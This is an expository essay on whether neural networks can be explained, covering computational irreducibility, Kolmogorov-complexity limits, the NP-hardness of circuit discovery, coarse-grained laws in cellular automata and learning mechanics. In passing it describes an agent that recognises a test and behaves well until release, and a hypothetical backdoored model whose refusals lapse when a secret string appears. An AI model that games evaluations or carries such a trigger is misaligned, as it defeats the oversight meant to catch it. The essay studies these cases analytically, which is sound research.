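A computation can also look complicated without being irreducible, as Rule 90 shows. Wolfram's pictures are evidence that people can't see how the arrays work, which is weaker than evidence that no shorter calculation exists.

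### Predicting one run and describing all of them

Irreducibility concerns processes that can go on for more and more steps, but a forward pass ends after a fixed number of layers. A network with 100 layers uses all 100 for every prompt, and for prompts of the same length it does about the same amount of arithmetic whether the question is easy or hard. Anyone who wants to know which token a model will favour after a particular prompt can run the model and find out in seconds, so a shortcut would save very little time.

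People usually want to know something about all the prompts a model might receive, such as whether any of them would get it to explain how to make a nerve agent. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of just ten tokens. Nobody can run them all, even though each run takes little compute. The networks that Kumar and colleagues studied are unusual because one picture shows the output for every possible input, which isn't feasible for a language model.

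Wolfram's *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (2026) gives examples of how little a list of successful runs can prove. One Turing machine with three states seems to add one to any number. It is correct from 0 to 6, but turns 7 into 9. Another machine, with four states, is correct up to 62 but turns 63 into 72. Each of these runs is short, so the difficulty is knowing which input to try rather than predicting a long process.

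Sometimes a proof can replace the missing tests. To add one to a binary number that contains a 0, a machine must change the last 0 to a 1 and any 1s after it to 0s. For example, 1011 becomes 1100. Wolfram proved by induction, in a few lines, that certain two-state machines do this correctly however many 1s follow the last 0. The proof shows that the machine handles the simplest case, and that if it handles a given number of 1s, it also handles one more.

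A proof of this sort can exist even when the process looks complicated. Another of Wolfram's examples is a three-colour automaton that turns a block of n cells into a block of 2n. Its pattern has a boundary on the right that either stays still or moves left, and a random-looking interior that can't die out by itself. Wolfram uses these facts to show, without predicting the interior in detail, that the boundary must keep eating into the interior until the pattern settles, so the automaton always doubles its input.

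A guarantee about how a program behaves on every input doesn't require predicting each output, which weakens the supposed trade-off between power and understandability. Someone can know that a calculator always multiplies correctly without knowing the product of two long numbers, so they still have a reason to use it. Wolfram asks why anyone would run a program if they could completely foresee what it would do, but a guarantee doesn't give them that foresight. He partly accepts this point, since he treats such guarantees as pockets of reducibility, but he doubts that they will extend far into trained networks, which he compares to trained wild animals.

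"This adding machine always returns n + 1" is an exact statement that someone can try to prove, but nobody has an equally exact statement of what counts as a helpful or harmless answer from a language model. Even where the standard is clear, theory offers limited help. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that existing theory often can't predict when neural networks will generalise or remain reliable.

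Without a proof, people can test a network on a sample of inputs, which works well for common behaviour but badly for rare behaviour. If one prompt in a billion produces a dangerous answer, a million random prompts have a 99.9% chance of missing it. Irreducibility does not settle whether anyone could do better by reasoning from the weights, or how long an explanation that covers every input would have to be.

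### Long reasoning and agents

Irreducibility becomes relevant again when a model runs many times in succession. A model that reasons in writing before it answers may make tens of thousands of forward passes, each continuing from the last. Like a cellular automaton, this process can continue for as long as the software allows.

Wolfram notes that a simplified transformer, applied repeatedly, resembles a tag system, a program that repeatedly removes a block of symbols from the front of a sequence and adds another block to the end, depending on what it removed. Tag systems can behave in extremely complicated ways. The comparison shows that long reasoning could be irreducible, but not that it usually is.

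Suppose a user asks a model to work out row 1,000 of Rule 30 step by step, and the model does it correctly. Predicting the model's answer then takes at least as much work as predicting that row, so if Rule 30 has no shortcut, neither does this prediction. But running the model takes far more computation than running Rule 30 directly. A simple program needs about a million cell updates, whereas a large language model needs billions of arithmetic operations to write a single token. The user can use the simple program instead because they know which procedure the model is following. In most long reasoning nobody knows the procedure beforehand, and interpretability researchers are trying to find it.

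The conclusion of a long answer can also be predictable even when its details are not. Because of random sampling, a model may work through a sum differently on two attempts but reach the same total both times.

Agents add a further difficulty because their inputs come from the world. An agent that answers someone's email will read messages that nobody has written yet. Someone with the agent's weights and unlimited computing power would still not know what those messages will contain. This lack of information would remain even if the network were easy to understand.

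It also limits the advice to run the agent in its actual environment. A company that does this might discover that the agent deletes files only after it has deleted the company's own. Researchers can use a copy of the environment instead, but the copy will differ from the original in ways that might affect the agent. In particular, an agent that recognised the test could behave well until it was released.

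### How good does a prediction have to be?

Other AI safety researchers made several of these points in reply to the ecosystem argument. They objected most strongly to dividing systems into reducible and irreducible ones. They said that systems vary in how hard they are to predict, which these labels don't show.

They also thought that supporters of the argument had confused predictions that are likely to hold in new conditions with predictions that are certain to. Scientific predictions are rarely certain, as Tabatabaei Ghomi also argues, but chemists' approximate models work much better in new conditions than ecologists' do. Networks are very complicated, like ecosystems, but experiments on them are as repeatable as any in chemistry. It is hard to know in advance whether the complexity or the repeatability will matter more.

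One of their examples was AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. Its opponents can't predict its moves, because anyone who could predict them would play as well as it does. But they can predict that it will win, and someone who understood roughly how it chooses moves could predict the win without watching a game. People also predict one another from goals and habits without knowing anything about individual neurons.

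Supporters had a good answer to the comparison with people. We learn about other people's goals mainly by watching what they do, so the example shows that coarse predictions are possible, but not that anyone can make them from a system's internals. Biologists likewise learned by watching animals that they seek sex even when it produces no offspring, and still know little about which genes cause this. A hidden intention to deceive might be just as hard to find in a network's weights.

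The comparison with the Human Brain Project is weaker. Neuroscientists could not read the strength of every connection in a brain, rerun the same brain from the same state, or record every change as it learned. Researchers can do all of this with a neural network. Critics also blamed the project's management, which had sidelined scientists who study thought and behaviour. The project's failure is a reason to expect slow progress, and supporters of the ecosystem argument said in the debate that this was what they meant.

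The alternative they recommended, testing agents in isolation, also depends on approximate prediction, because a test is useful only if the agent behaves similarly outside it.

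## Limits on short explanations and on finding them

Irreducibility rules out, at most, a shortcut in the number of steps. Two other arguments against a shortcut don't depend on irreducibility. The first is that an accurate description of a large network would be far too long for anyone to use. The second is that even if a short explanation existed, finding it would take too long.

### Most functions have no short description

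The argument about length needs a measure that doesn't depend on how concisely someone writes. The usual choice is Kolmogorov complexity, which for a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it for every input. The programming language matters little, because a program that translates one language into another adds only a fixed number of bits. No algorithm can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every function, but we can still learn a lot by counting.

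Suppose a bank accepts or rejects applicants based on their answers to 20 yes-or-no questions. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets of answers. The bank can write any rule as a table with one bit for each set, so every rule can be described in 1,048,576 bits, and there are 2^1,048,576 different rules.

Each description describes at most one rule, so the number of rules with a description at least 10 bits shorter can't exceed the number of such descriptions. There is one string of no bits, two of one bit, four of two bits and so on, which makes 2^(k+1) − 1 strings of at most k bits. Here k is 1,048,566, so there are fewer than 2^1,048,567 short descriptions. There are 2^1,048,576 rules, so the share that have a short description is below 2^1,048,567 / 2^1,048,576 = 1/2⁹, or 1 in 512. For a saving of 100 bits, the share is below 1 in 2⁹⁹.

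Allowing some errors shortens explanations less than one might hope. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, compares a fixed explanation with a randomly chosen rule. They agree on about half of the inputs, and for 20 questions the chance that they agree on three quarters or more is at most about 1 in 2^189,000. There are fewer than 2^180,001 explanations of up to 180,000 bits, so hardly any rules have an explanation that short that gets three quarters of the cases right. Rao states the result for explanations almost as long as the table, which is too strong, because an explanation that stored 60% of the table and answered "reject" everywhere else would be wrong in only about 20% of cases.

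Trained networks, however, are among the few functions that the counting argument doesn't cover, because their weights are far shorter than a table of their outputs. A table of a language model's most likely next token for every ten-token prompt would have about 10⁴⁷ entries, while a trillion 16-bit weights take up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. We still need to know how much shorter than the weights a description could be, and we can't determine that by counting.

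Even a short description might not help, as with the zip file. If a standard random-number generator made the random choices in Wolfram's mutation program, the program and the generator's starting number would completely describe a tangled 50-step array. That description would fit on a page, but it wouldn't explain how the array works.

### Explanations simpler than the model

Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem concerns a particular model rather than a typical function. Let K(f) be the Kolmogorov complexity of the model's behaviour f, and K(g) that of an explanation g. If K(g) < K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then f and g give different outputs for at least one input. This is because if g agreed with f on every input, the program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

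The theorem treats an explanation as a program that must return the same outputs as the model when given the same inputs. It compares the length of that program with K(f), the length of the shortest description of the model's behaviour, not with the size of the weights file. If a trillion-weight network only added two numbers, K(f) would be tiny and "it adds" would be a perfect explanation. So the theorem restricts explanations of a real network only if the network's behaviour is complex, which the theorem doesn't show.

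The theorem also guarantees only that a simpler explanation is wrong somewhere, and the error can be very rare. Suppose a calculator multiplies 20-digit numbers correctly except for one randomly chosen pair. "It multiplies" is simpler than a full account of the calculator and is wrong in about one case in 10⁴⁰. Rao derives a lower bound on an explanation's worst error, but the bound doesn't limit how rarely that error occurs. Rao also proves that, for a given length, the best explanation of behaviour near one input has a worst error no larger than that of the best explanation covering all inputs. Someone who only wants to understand one loan decision may therefore need a much shorter explanation.

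Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in the model's performance. They prove that four conditions can't all hold: the model works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is short enough to read, and the explanation is completely faithful. Leaving out small terms, their inequality for a question x and its correct answer y is

−log₂ Q(y|x) + L ≥ C(y|x)

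Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer y, L is the length in bits of a faithful explanation of how the model responds to x, and C(y|x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces y from x. A program can use the explanation to work out the model's probabilities, then pick out y with −log₂ Q(y|x) extra bits, which is three bits if y has a probability of 1/8. The explanation and the extra bits together are one way to produce y from x, so their total length, L − log₂ Q(y|x), is at least C(y|x).

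Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. This advice is sensible, but their theorem supports it less than it seems to. One way to produce an answer is to print it, so C(y|x) can hardly exceed the answer's length. For an answer of 300 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 4,700 bits, or 670 characters of plain text. The inequality therefore can't require an explanation of that answer to be longer than a paragraph, or a general explanation to be much longer than the model's longest answer. Suzuki and Wang also acknowledge that nobody can calculate how complex real environments are, so the claim that these environments are complex enough for the conflict to arise remains a hypothesis.

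### Terabytes, paragraphs and rules

Hendrycks and Hiscott make a less formal argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that people can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, under a kilobyte. Producing that explanation would mean compressing the model by a factor of more than a billion. They suggest that if this were possible, engineers could have built a far smaller model in the first place. They quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago".

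They are probably right that no one-paragraph explanation is enough. But the fact that nobody has found a much smaller model is weak evidence that none is possible, because training can miss simple solutions, as it did with the skull picture and the 50-step arrays. An explanation can also be long and still be useful if people can consult it one part at a time, as mechanics do with an aircraft manual. And it can refer to information it doesn't contain. For example, "When someone asks for a country's capital, it gives the one in the atlas" covers about 200 answers in a line, because the atlas supplies the rest. The atlas would count towards the explanation's Kolmogorov complexity, but a reader who already has an atlas needs only that line.

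The core of Quan Cheng's *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* is a proof by contradiction based on an idea like Hinton's.

1. Suppose that someone has fully explained a language model.
2. They then have a set of human-readable rules that describes its behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
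5. The rules therefore can't cover everything the model does, which contradicts step 2.

Expert systems were the leading approach to AI in the 1980s. Engineers interviewed specialists, wrote down their knowledge as if-then rules, and had a computer apply them. These systems succeeded in some narrow fields but failed as a general approach. Cheng argues that they failed because experts can't put the most valuable part of their expertise into words.

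Step 4 is true of the rules that people wrote, but the argument works only if it is true of every set of rules that anyone could write. The instructions for the model's own arithmetic, such as "multiply these two numbers, and if the result is negative, replace it with zero", are a set of rules that matches the model. Each instruction is readable and together they reproduce everything the model does, but there are billions of them. Cheng could reply that nobody can read billions of rules. But then "human-readable" has to mean "short enough for people to read", and step 4 becomes the same claim the argument was supposed to prove, that no short set of rules matches a language model.

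The history of expert systems is also a poor guide to what people might extract from a network. Cheng's example of unspoken skill is a butcher in an ancient Chinese story, whose cuts depend on the angle of the wrist, the wear on the blade and many other things. An interviewer can only ask the butcher about his skill, but a researcher can read a network's weights and run experiments on them. Even if no set of rules could describe some of a model's behaviour, rules might still describe other behaviour that is valuable. For example, the two attention components that complete "Michael Jordan" are useful, and people understand how they work.

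Cheng also cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a model could not explain itself. But that theorem concerns what a formal system can prove, and it doesn't stop a system from containing a full description of itself. For example, programmers can write short programs that print their own code.

Hendrycks and Hiscott, who would rather study patterns of activity across many units, raise the most serious objection to short explanations. They argue that compression loses the edge cases, where risks often arise. Suppose a model refuses every request for help with a weapon unless the prompt contains a particular string of ten random letters. "It refuses" is correct for practically every prompt that anyone will type, but it leaves out the most important fact about the model. Specifying ten letters takes only about 47 bits, so a complete explanation would still fit in one sentence, but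 finding the letters would be hard.

### Searching for a circuit

Reverse engineers often begin by looking for a circuit that accounts for some behaviour. In a language model, attention heads are the components that copy information between tokens. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads each has 144 heads, which can form 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, subsets. A computer that tested a billion subsets per second would need about 7 × 10²⁶ years to try them all.

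A large number of candidates doesn't by itself make a search hard. A pack of 144 numbered cards has more than 10²⁴⁹ possible orders, but anyone can sort it in a few minutes. To show that finding circuits is hard, someone has to rule out a similarly efficient method for finding them.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, studied the task of determining whether a network has a sufficient circuit no larger than a given size. They considered simple layered networks without attention, which transformers contain in the layers that work on one token at a time. A circuit here is a subset of the units, with the connections between them. It is sufficient if removing all the other units leaves the network's output unchanged. The local version of the task requires this for one given input, and the global version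 for every possible input.

They proved that both versions are NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning a time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. A polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still listed the question as unsolved at the end of November 2026.

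One of the proofs starts from the NP-hard problem of determining, from a list of who knows whom at a party, whether some k guests all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues turn the list into a network with one unit for each guest, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. They choose the weights so that the network has a sufficient circuit of k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2 units exactly when k guests all know one another. When k is 4, the circuit has 12 units, with four for the guests, six for the pairs and the two extra ones. A fast way to find small circuits would therefore also be a fast way to find groups of mutual acquaintances.

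Some NP-hard problems become manageable when a particular quantity is small, but under another standard conjecture, this one stays hard even if the weights, the number of inputs and the circuit itself are all small. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can always get as close as we like, in percentage terms, to the size of the smallest circuit, or always come within a fixed number of units of it. The 2024 theorems don't rule out a polynomial-time method that always finds a circuit at most twice as large as necessary.

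*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) extended the analysis to many other tasks, including some a computer can do quickly.

| Task | For given inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit below a given size | NP-complete | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Find a small set of units whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
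| Find a small set of units that changes the output to a chosen one when they receive their activity from another input | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a sufficient circuit and one unit that it can't do without | Polynomial time | Open |
| Find units that are active for one set of inputs and inactive for another | Polynomial time | Open |

NP-complete problems are the NP-hard problems that are also in NP. The global search for a sufficient circuit is harder because even checking a proposed circuit is difficult. A researcher can check a circuit on one input by running it and the network and comparing their outputs, but checking it on every input requires showing that no input makes the outputs differ.

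The fourth task in the table is easy because it can be solved by removing units one at a time, without putting any back, until the output changes. The circuit just before the last removal reproduces the output, and it needs the last unit removed to do so. A network of 10,000 units requires at most 10,000 runs, but the resulting circuit may still contain many units that contribute nothing.

Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of existing methods. One well-known program removes a component whenever doing so changes the model's behaviour only slightly. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find the smallest circuits, but it is well suited to the easier task. That would account for its successes, and also for circuits that are too large or that fail on new inputs. The usual standard of success is also local. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026),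 researchers count a capability's circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on a chosen dataset. The choice of dataset matters. In an experiment described in *Certified Circuits* (2026), the circuits found by another popular method changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts.

### Hard networks and trained networks

These theorems concern the worst case, so they imply that every fast method fails on some networks, but not necessarily on the ones people train. The party network is hard to analyse because Adolfi and colleagues chose its weights for that purpose, and nobody has shown that training produces anything similar. Engineers often solve large NP-complete problems in practice. For example, they have good programs for satisfiability, the task of finding values that make a long logical formula true. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could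 translate the local circuit problems into satisfiability problems and use the same programs.

They accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but say the evidence so far is against it. That evidence is mostly that methods disagree with one another or find circuits that don't hold up. These failures could come from the methods as easily as from the networks, so they don't show that the search is hard.

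People also seldom need the smallest circuit. If the smallest has 12 units, one with 15 is probably almost as easy to study. Researchers can therefore use approximate methods. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes one for language models that needs a polynomial amount of computation.

In the 2024 paper, Adolfi and colleagues argue mainly against the belief that full access to a network makes it easy to extract what the network has learned. Their argument is persuasive, because a researcher who can test any of 2¹⁴⁴ subsets still doesn't know which one to test. They also suggest that there may be no shortcuts to theory inside networks. This goes further than their theorems, and they make it conditional on the results holding more generally.

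The difficulty of a search can depend on details of the network as well as on the number of candidates. There are about 141 trillion strings of ten letters, so someone who looked for the weapon model's secret string by trying 1,000 prompts per second could need about 4,500 years. If the network checks the letters one by one, and each correct letter leaves a visible trace in the activations, a researcher could find the string in at most 260 tries. If it instead scrambles the whole string and compares the result with a stored value, as computers do with passwords, a partly correct guess may leave no trace that helps the search.

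## The case for higher-level laws

Irreducibility, long descriptions and hard searches are obstacles to an exact account of a system, one that gets every cell or output right. Those who expect higher-level laws, like the laws of gases, want a less detailed account. They think emergence itself provides the shortcut. When a few large-scale quantities determine one another, anyone who knows them can ignore the details of the parts.

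### Update, then summarise

A coarse-graining replaces a system's detailed state with fewer variables, but those variables don't always follow a law of their own. Suppose a number doubles at every step. The last digit of 2x depends only on the last digit of x, so the current last digit is enough to predict all the later ones. The first digit isn't enough to predict even the next one, because 14 and 17 both start with 1 but double to 28 and 34.

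In general, let f update the detailed state x, let P summarise it, and let g update the summary. The summary has a law of its own if

P(f(x)) = g(P(x)) for every x.

Updating the details and then summarising must give the same result as summarising and then updating the summary with g. If it does, someone who only wants the summary can summarise once and then apply g as often as they like, without returning to the details.

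In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for higher-level laws in the elementary cellular automata. They divided the row of cells into blocks of N cells, ran the rule N steps at a time, and replaced each block with one coarse cell. In N steps, only a block and its two neighbours can affect what the block becomes, so the coarse cells can follow another elementary rule.

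One of Israeli and Goldenfeld's examples is Rule 146, which produces a random-looking pattern. It makes a new cell black if the three old cells are 001, 100 or 111. They grouped the cells into blocks of three and made a coarse cell black only if all three cells in its block were black. The coarse cells then follow Rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black.

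We can check this by working backwards. Three black cells in a row must come from five old cells in which every run of three is 001, 100 or 111. If the first run is 001, the next begins with 01, and no run beginning with 01 gives black. If the first run is 100, the next must be 001, which is again followed by a run beginning with 01. So all five old cells must be black. By the same argument, those five must come from seven black cells one step earlier, and those seven from nine, which are the block and its two neighbours.

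Rule 128 is easy to predict. A coarse cell is black after t steps if the 2t + 1 coarse cells centred on it were all black at the start. So three given cells of Rule 146 are all black at step 3,000 only if the 6,003 cells centred on them were all black in the starting row. Finding this out by simulating Rule 146 would take about nine million cell updates.

The drawback is that the other seven patterns a block can have, from 000 to 110, all count as white, even though they lead to different futures. Replacing one with another can alter cells further and further away, but none of these changes ever shows up in the coarse row. If a fair coin decides each starting cell, 6,003 black cells in a row practically never occur, so the forecast is almost always "not all black". The law is exact, but it leaves out the random-looking texture that made Rule 146 seem unpredictable.

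Israeli and Goldenfeld also found coarse-grainings that lose only irrelevant information. With blocks of six cells, Rule 146 has two pairs of patterns whose differences disappear within a few steps. Merging each pair keeps all the long-run behaviour but hardly simplifies anything, since it only reduces the number of block patterns from 64 to 62.

### How many rules have large-scale laws?

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 they could not coarse-grain were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of these with left and right or black and white swapped. So they found no shortcut of this kind for Rule 30 either, although their search was limited. They could test every two-colour summary only for blocks of up to four cells, and they suspect that with more computing power they would have found laws for the rest.

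Some of the 240 successes are nearly worthless. Rule 110, the one elementary rule they knew to be universal, never produces the pattern 01010. They coloured each block of five cells black if it has that pattern and white otherwise. The resulting law, that every block is white after one step, never fails. They present this as an irreducible system with a predictable large-scale law, but they infer irreducibility from universality, a looser standard than Zwirn and Delahaye's definition.

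Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, has better examples. Rule 184 is a simple model of single-lane traffic, in which each black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. When cells are grouped in blocks of two, each block is empty, half full or full, and an exact law governs how these three densities change. This description shows roughly where the road is open, where traffic flows and where there are jams, but not which half of a block a car is in. The paper also coarse-grains a universal automaton with 14 colours into one with four colours that never change. The coarse-grained version keeps three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out the complicated activity around them.

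With blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules have a two-colour summary with a law, compared with about one in 16 million random four-colour automata. Israeli and Goldenfeld explain this high rate by the fact that the table of what blocks do gets enormous as blocks grow, but a short program can always generate it by applying the original rule repeatedly. They argue that almost every automaton therefore has a coarse-graining at some large enough scale. They couldn't prove this, and part of their numerical evidence includes patterns that never occur, which yield laws as empty as Rule 110's.

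These results show that a system can behave simply at a larger scale even if its details are irreducible. Wolfram accepts this when he talks about pockets of reducibility. The results don't show that the available laws will answer people's questions.

### Closed levels

Many systems are partly random, so laws about their large-scale variables can at best give probabilities. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger et al., 2024) describes when such a law doesn't need the small-scale details. The paper compares this to software. When a program computes c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, but not on what each electron in the computer is doing.

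Their simplest physical example is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, one of n molecules is picked at random and moves to the other chamber with probability q. Suppose n is 40, q is 1/2, and 30 molecules are on the left. The chosen molecule is on the left with probability 0.75, so the left-hand count falls by one with probability 0.375, rises by one with probability 0.125, and otherwise stays the same. Knowing which 30 molecules are on the left would not improve this forecast, even though the molecules have about 1.1 trillion possible arrangements and the count has only 41 possible values.

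Rosas and colleagues call a variable like this count informationally closed. If X is the detailed process and Z the large-scale one, the condition is

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z),

where I measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. "More than half the molecules are on the left" is not closed in this sense. With 21 molecules on the left it can become false at the next step, but with 40 it will stay true for at least 19 more steps.

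Rosas and colleagues also define causal closure, which concerns what someone could control. Two detailed histories belong in the same group if they give the same forecast for Z, and the histories of Z itself are grouped in the same way. Z is causally closed if the two groupings match, so that every difference that matters to Z's future is visible in Z. They prove that a variable is causally closed exactly when it is informationally closed. In the gas example, someone who wants to control the future count only has to set the present count, and gains nothing by choosing which molecules to move.

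A closed level can save a lot of computation. One example is a simulation of refugees moving between locations. Under certain conditions, the numbers of people at each location form a closed level, so a program can update those numbers without following every person. The saving grows with the population, and the program forecasts the numbers as well as the full simulation does.

But a variable can be informationally closed and still be useless. A part of a system that is pure noise is closed, because no amount of detail helps to predict it. Rosas and colleagues treat such levels as computationally trivial. A neural network might have many useless closed variables and none that corresponds to honesty or an intention to cause harm.

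### Shortcuts that make descriptions longer

A network without enough compute to simulate a system exactly might learn its large-scale patterns instead. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines emergence in terms of what an observer with limited compute has to learn.

Finzi and colleagues consider all programs that can predict some data within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises the program's length plus the number of bits needed to correct its predictions. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, written S_T, and measures how much structure an observer with that time limit can use. The number of correction bits measures how much looks random to that observer. When they trained networks to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead, the networks quickly mastered Rule 15 and made no progress on Rule 30. On Rule 54, which produces moving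 structures like the gliders in the Game of Life, the networks kept improving with more computation. Rule 54 therefore had the highest epiplexity of the three.

The definition of emergence compares an observer with little time, T₁, and one with much more, T₂. Let Φ update a system of size n once, and let Φᵏ update it k times. The system is emergent if, as n grows,

- S_T₁ − S_T₂ stays within a constant when both observers predict Φ(X) from X;
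- S_T₁ − S_T₂ grows without limit when both predict Φᵏ(X) from X.

Both observers need about the same program for one step. For many steps, the one with more time can repeat that program, while the other needs a growing catalogue of objects, speeds and collisions. Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on Rule 54, but they haven't proved that the Game of Life meets this definition.

Some networks were trained to predict the row 64 steps ahead directly, and others to reach it by writing out 16 rows, each four steps after the last. With little computation, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity at first rose as computation increased. Past a certain amount, the networks that wrote out 16 rows suddenly did better, and epiplexity dropped sharply. Writing out two, four or eight rows gave no advantage.

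Finzi and colleagues think the direct networks were learning gliders and the rules for their collisions, until a network had enough computation to learn the short rule and apply it repeatedly. The sudden drop fits this explanation well. But they inferred it from the length of the descriptions rather than by finding gliders inside the networks. A large collection of unrelated rules of thumb would also have made the descriptions longer.

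If their interpretation is right, it complicates the case for higher-level laws. Rule 146's coarse law is simple and saves steps. A catalogue of gliders also saves steps, but it does so by making the description longer. A network's own shortcuts could be like the glider catalogue, and too long for people to use.

### Large-scale variables in language models

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that AI researchers use the word "emergence" too freely. To call a behaviour emergent, they require at minimum that someone identify coarse-grained variables inside the network that explain or predict it without reference to individual weights and activations. They don't consider a surprising skill or a sudden jump in test scores as models grow to be enough.

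Krakauer and colleagues conclude that outward behaviour can't settle whether a network has emergent properties, because networks differ from gases. Gas molecules are nearly identical and nobody adjusts them one by one, so any large-scale order comes from their interactions. Training adjusts each of a network's weights separately using a vast amount of text, so it may have put a skill in piece by piece. The researchers don't rule out emergent properties in networks, since brains and ant colonies also adapt to their surroundings and have them.

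Their best candidate from language modelling is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that its activations represent the state of the board. The legal moves in Othello depend only on the board and whose turn it is, so if the network uses this representation to choose moves, knowing which of three states each of the 64 squares is in would be enough to predict which moves it treats as legal. Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that it does, and they cite another study that described the supposed board model as a large bag of heuristics.

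The standard is demanding but reasonable, and closure gives a way to apply it. Researchers can test a proposed variable by checking whether adding the rest of the activations improves the forecast. If it does, the variable omits information that helps predict the behaviour.

In their AI Frontiers article, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend looking for such variables from the top down, as meteorologists study fronts and storms before molecules. They favour representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many units. In a simple version, a researcher records a model's activations while it follows instructions to be honest, and then to lie. If three units average (4, 1, 2) in the honest cases and (1, 1, 3) in the dishonest ones, the difference, (3, 0, −1), is a direction that separates the two. To score a new activation, the researcher multiplies each entry by the matching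 entry in the direction and adds the products. An activation of (2, 5, 1) scores 6 + 0 − 1 = 5, and (1, 5, 4) scores 3 + 0 − 4 = −1, so the first looks more honest. The researcher can also add a multiple of the direction to the activations to try to make the model more honest.

Hendrycks and Hiscott report that such methods have made models more honest and harder to manipulate, removed dangerous knowledge and changed models' values, but they give no measurements of how well any of these worked. Their main evidence for the top-down approach is that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. This suggests that individual parts matter less than one might expect, but a system with many redundant parts would survive such removals whether or not a few large-scale variables governed it.

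A direction for honesty is also incomplete as a higher-level law, because it supplies the summary P but not g, the rule for what happens next. Changing the model's behaviour by pushing a variable doesn't show that the variable determines that behaviour. A better test would be to collect many cases with the same honesty score and check whether anything else in the activations helps predict which answers are lies.

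### A mechanics of training

Simon and colleagues have better evidence for simple laws, but mostly for laws about training. They call the theory they expect "learning mechanics". Mechanics describes how forces move objects through space, and they want a similar account of how the training data and the learning algorithm move a network's weights. They regard complexity as the main obstacle, since researchers can already record the whole training process.

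One of the laws they list is the "edge of stability", which can be illustrated with a single weight, w. Suppose the error is ½sw², where s is the sharpness, or how steeply the error curves. Each step of gradient descent with step size η changes w to w − ηsw, or (1 − ηs)w. The weight approaches zero if s is below 2/η and swings ever more widely if s is above it. With a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20. At a sharpness of 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5, while at 25 it multiplies w by −1.5. Large networks also have a sharpness, measured in the direction where the error curves most. In many experiments with plain gradient descent, it rises during training until it is close to 2/η and then hovers there. The sharpness thus follows a simple pattern even though billions of weights are changing in complicated ways.

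Other laws already save engineers work. Finding a good step size for a large network by trial and error takes a lot of computation, but with the right scaling rule, engineers can find it on a small network and carry it over. Finzi and colleagues used such a rule in their experiments, dividing a base value by the number of inputs to each layer. With their base value of 0.03 for some cellular automata, a layer with 64 inputs gets a step size of about 0.0005, and one with 512 inputs about 0.00006.

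These are real shortcuts, since engineers can use them to learn something about a large training run before paying for it. But people who ask whether a model will deceive them aren't worried about sharpness and step size. Simon and colleagues hope that a mature theory will also identify variables that regulators could use. They expect it to work alongside mechanistic interpretability, with learning mechanics as the physics of neural networks and interpretability as their biology. The comparison implies a significant limit on learning mechanics, because physics doesn't explain to doctors what a particular organ does.

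### Finding the variables

There is some reason to think language models contain useful variables. A model that gives the same answer to "What is the capital of Spain?" and "Which city is Spain's capital?" must treat the two prompts alike at some stage, even though it starts with different tokens. Models have to do this for a vast number of prompts with a limited number of weights, so they probably ignore many irrelevant differences. But this doesn't show that a behaviour like deception depends on one variable instead of thousands of separate habits.

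Even if the variables exist, someone has to find them. Physicists could measure pressure and temperature long before they could explain them in terms of molecules, but nobody has a list of what to measure in a network, and there may be too many candidates to try them all. In the automata, for example, a block of N cells has 2ᴺ patterns, and a two-colour summary assigns one of two colours to each, so there are 2 to the power 2ᴺ summaries. That is 65,536 for blocks of four cells and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven. A computer that tried a thousand summaries per second would need about 10²⁸ years to get through the seven-cell ones.

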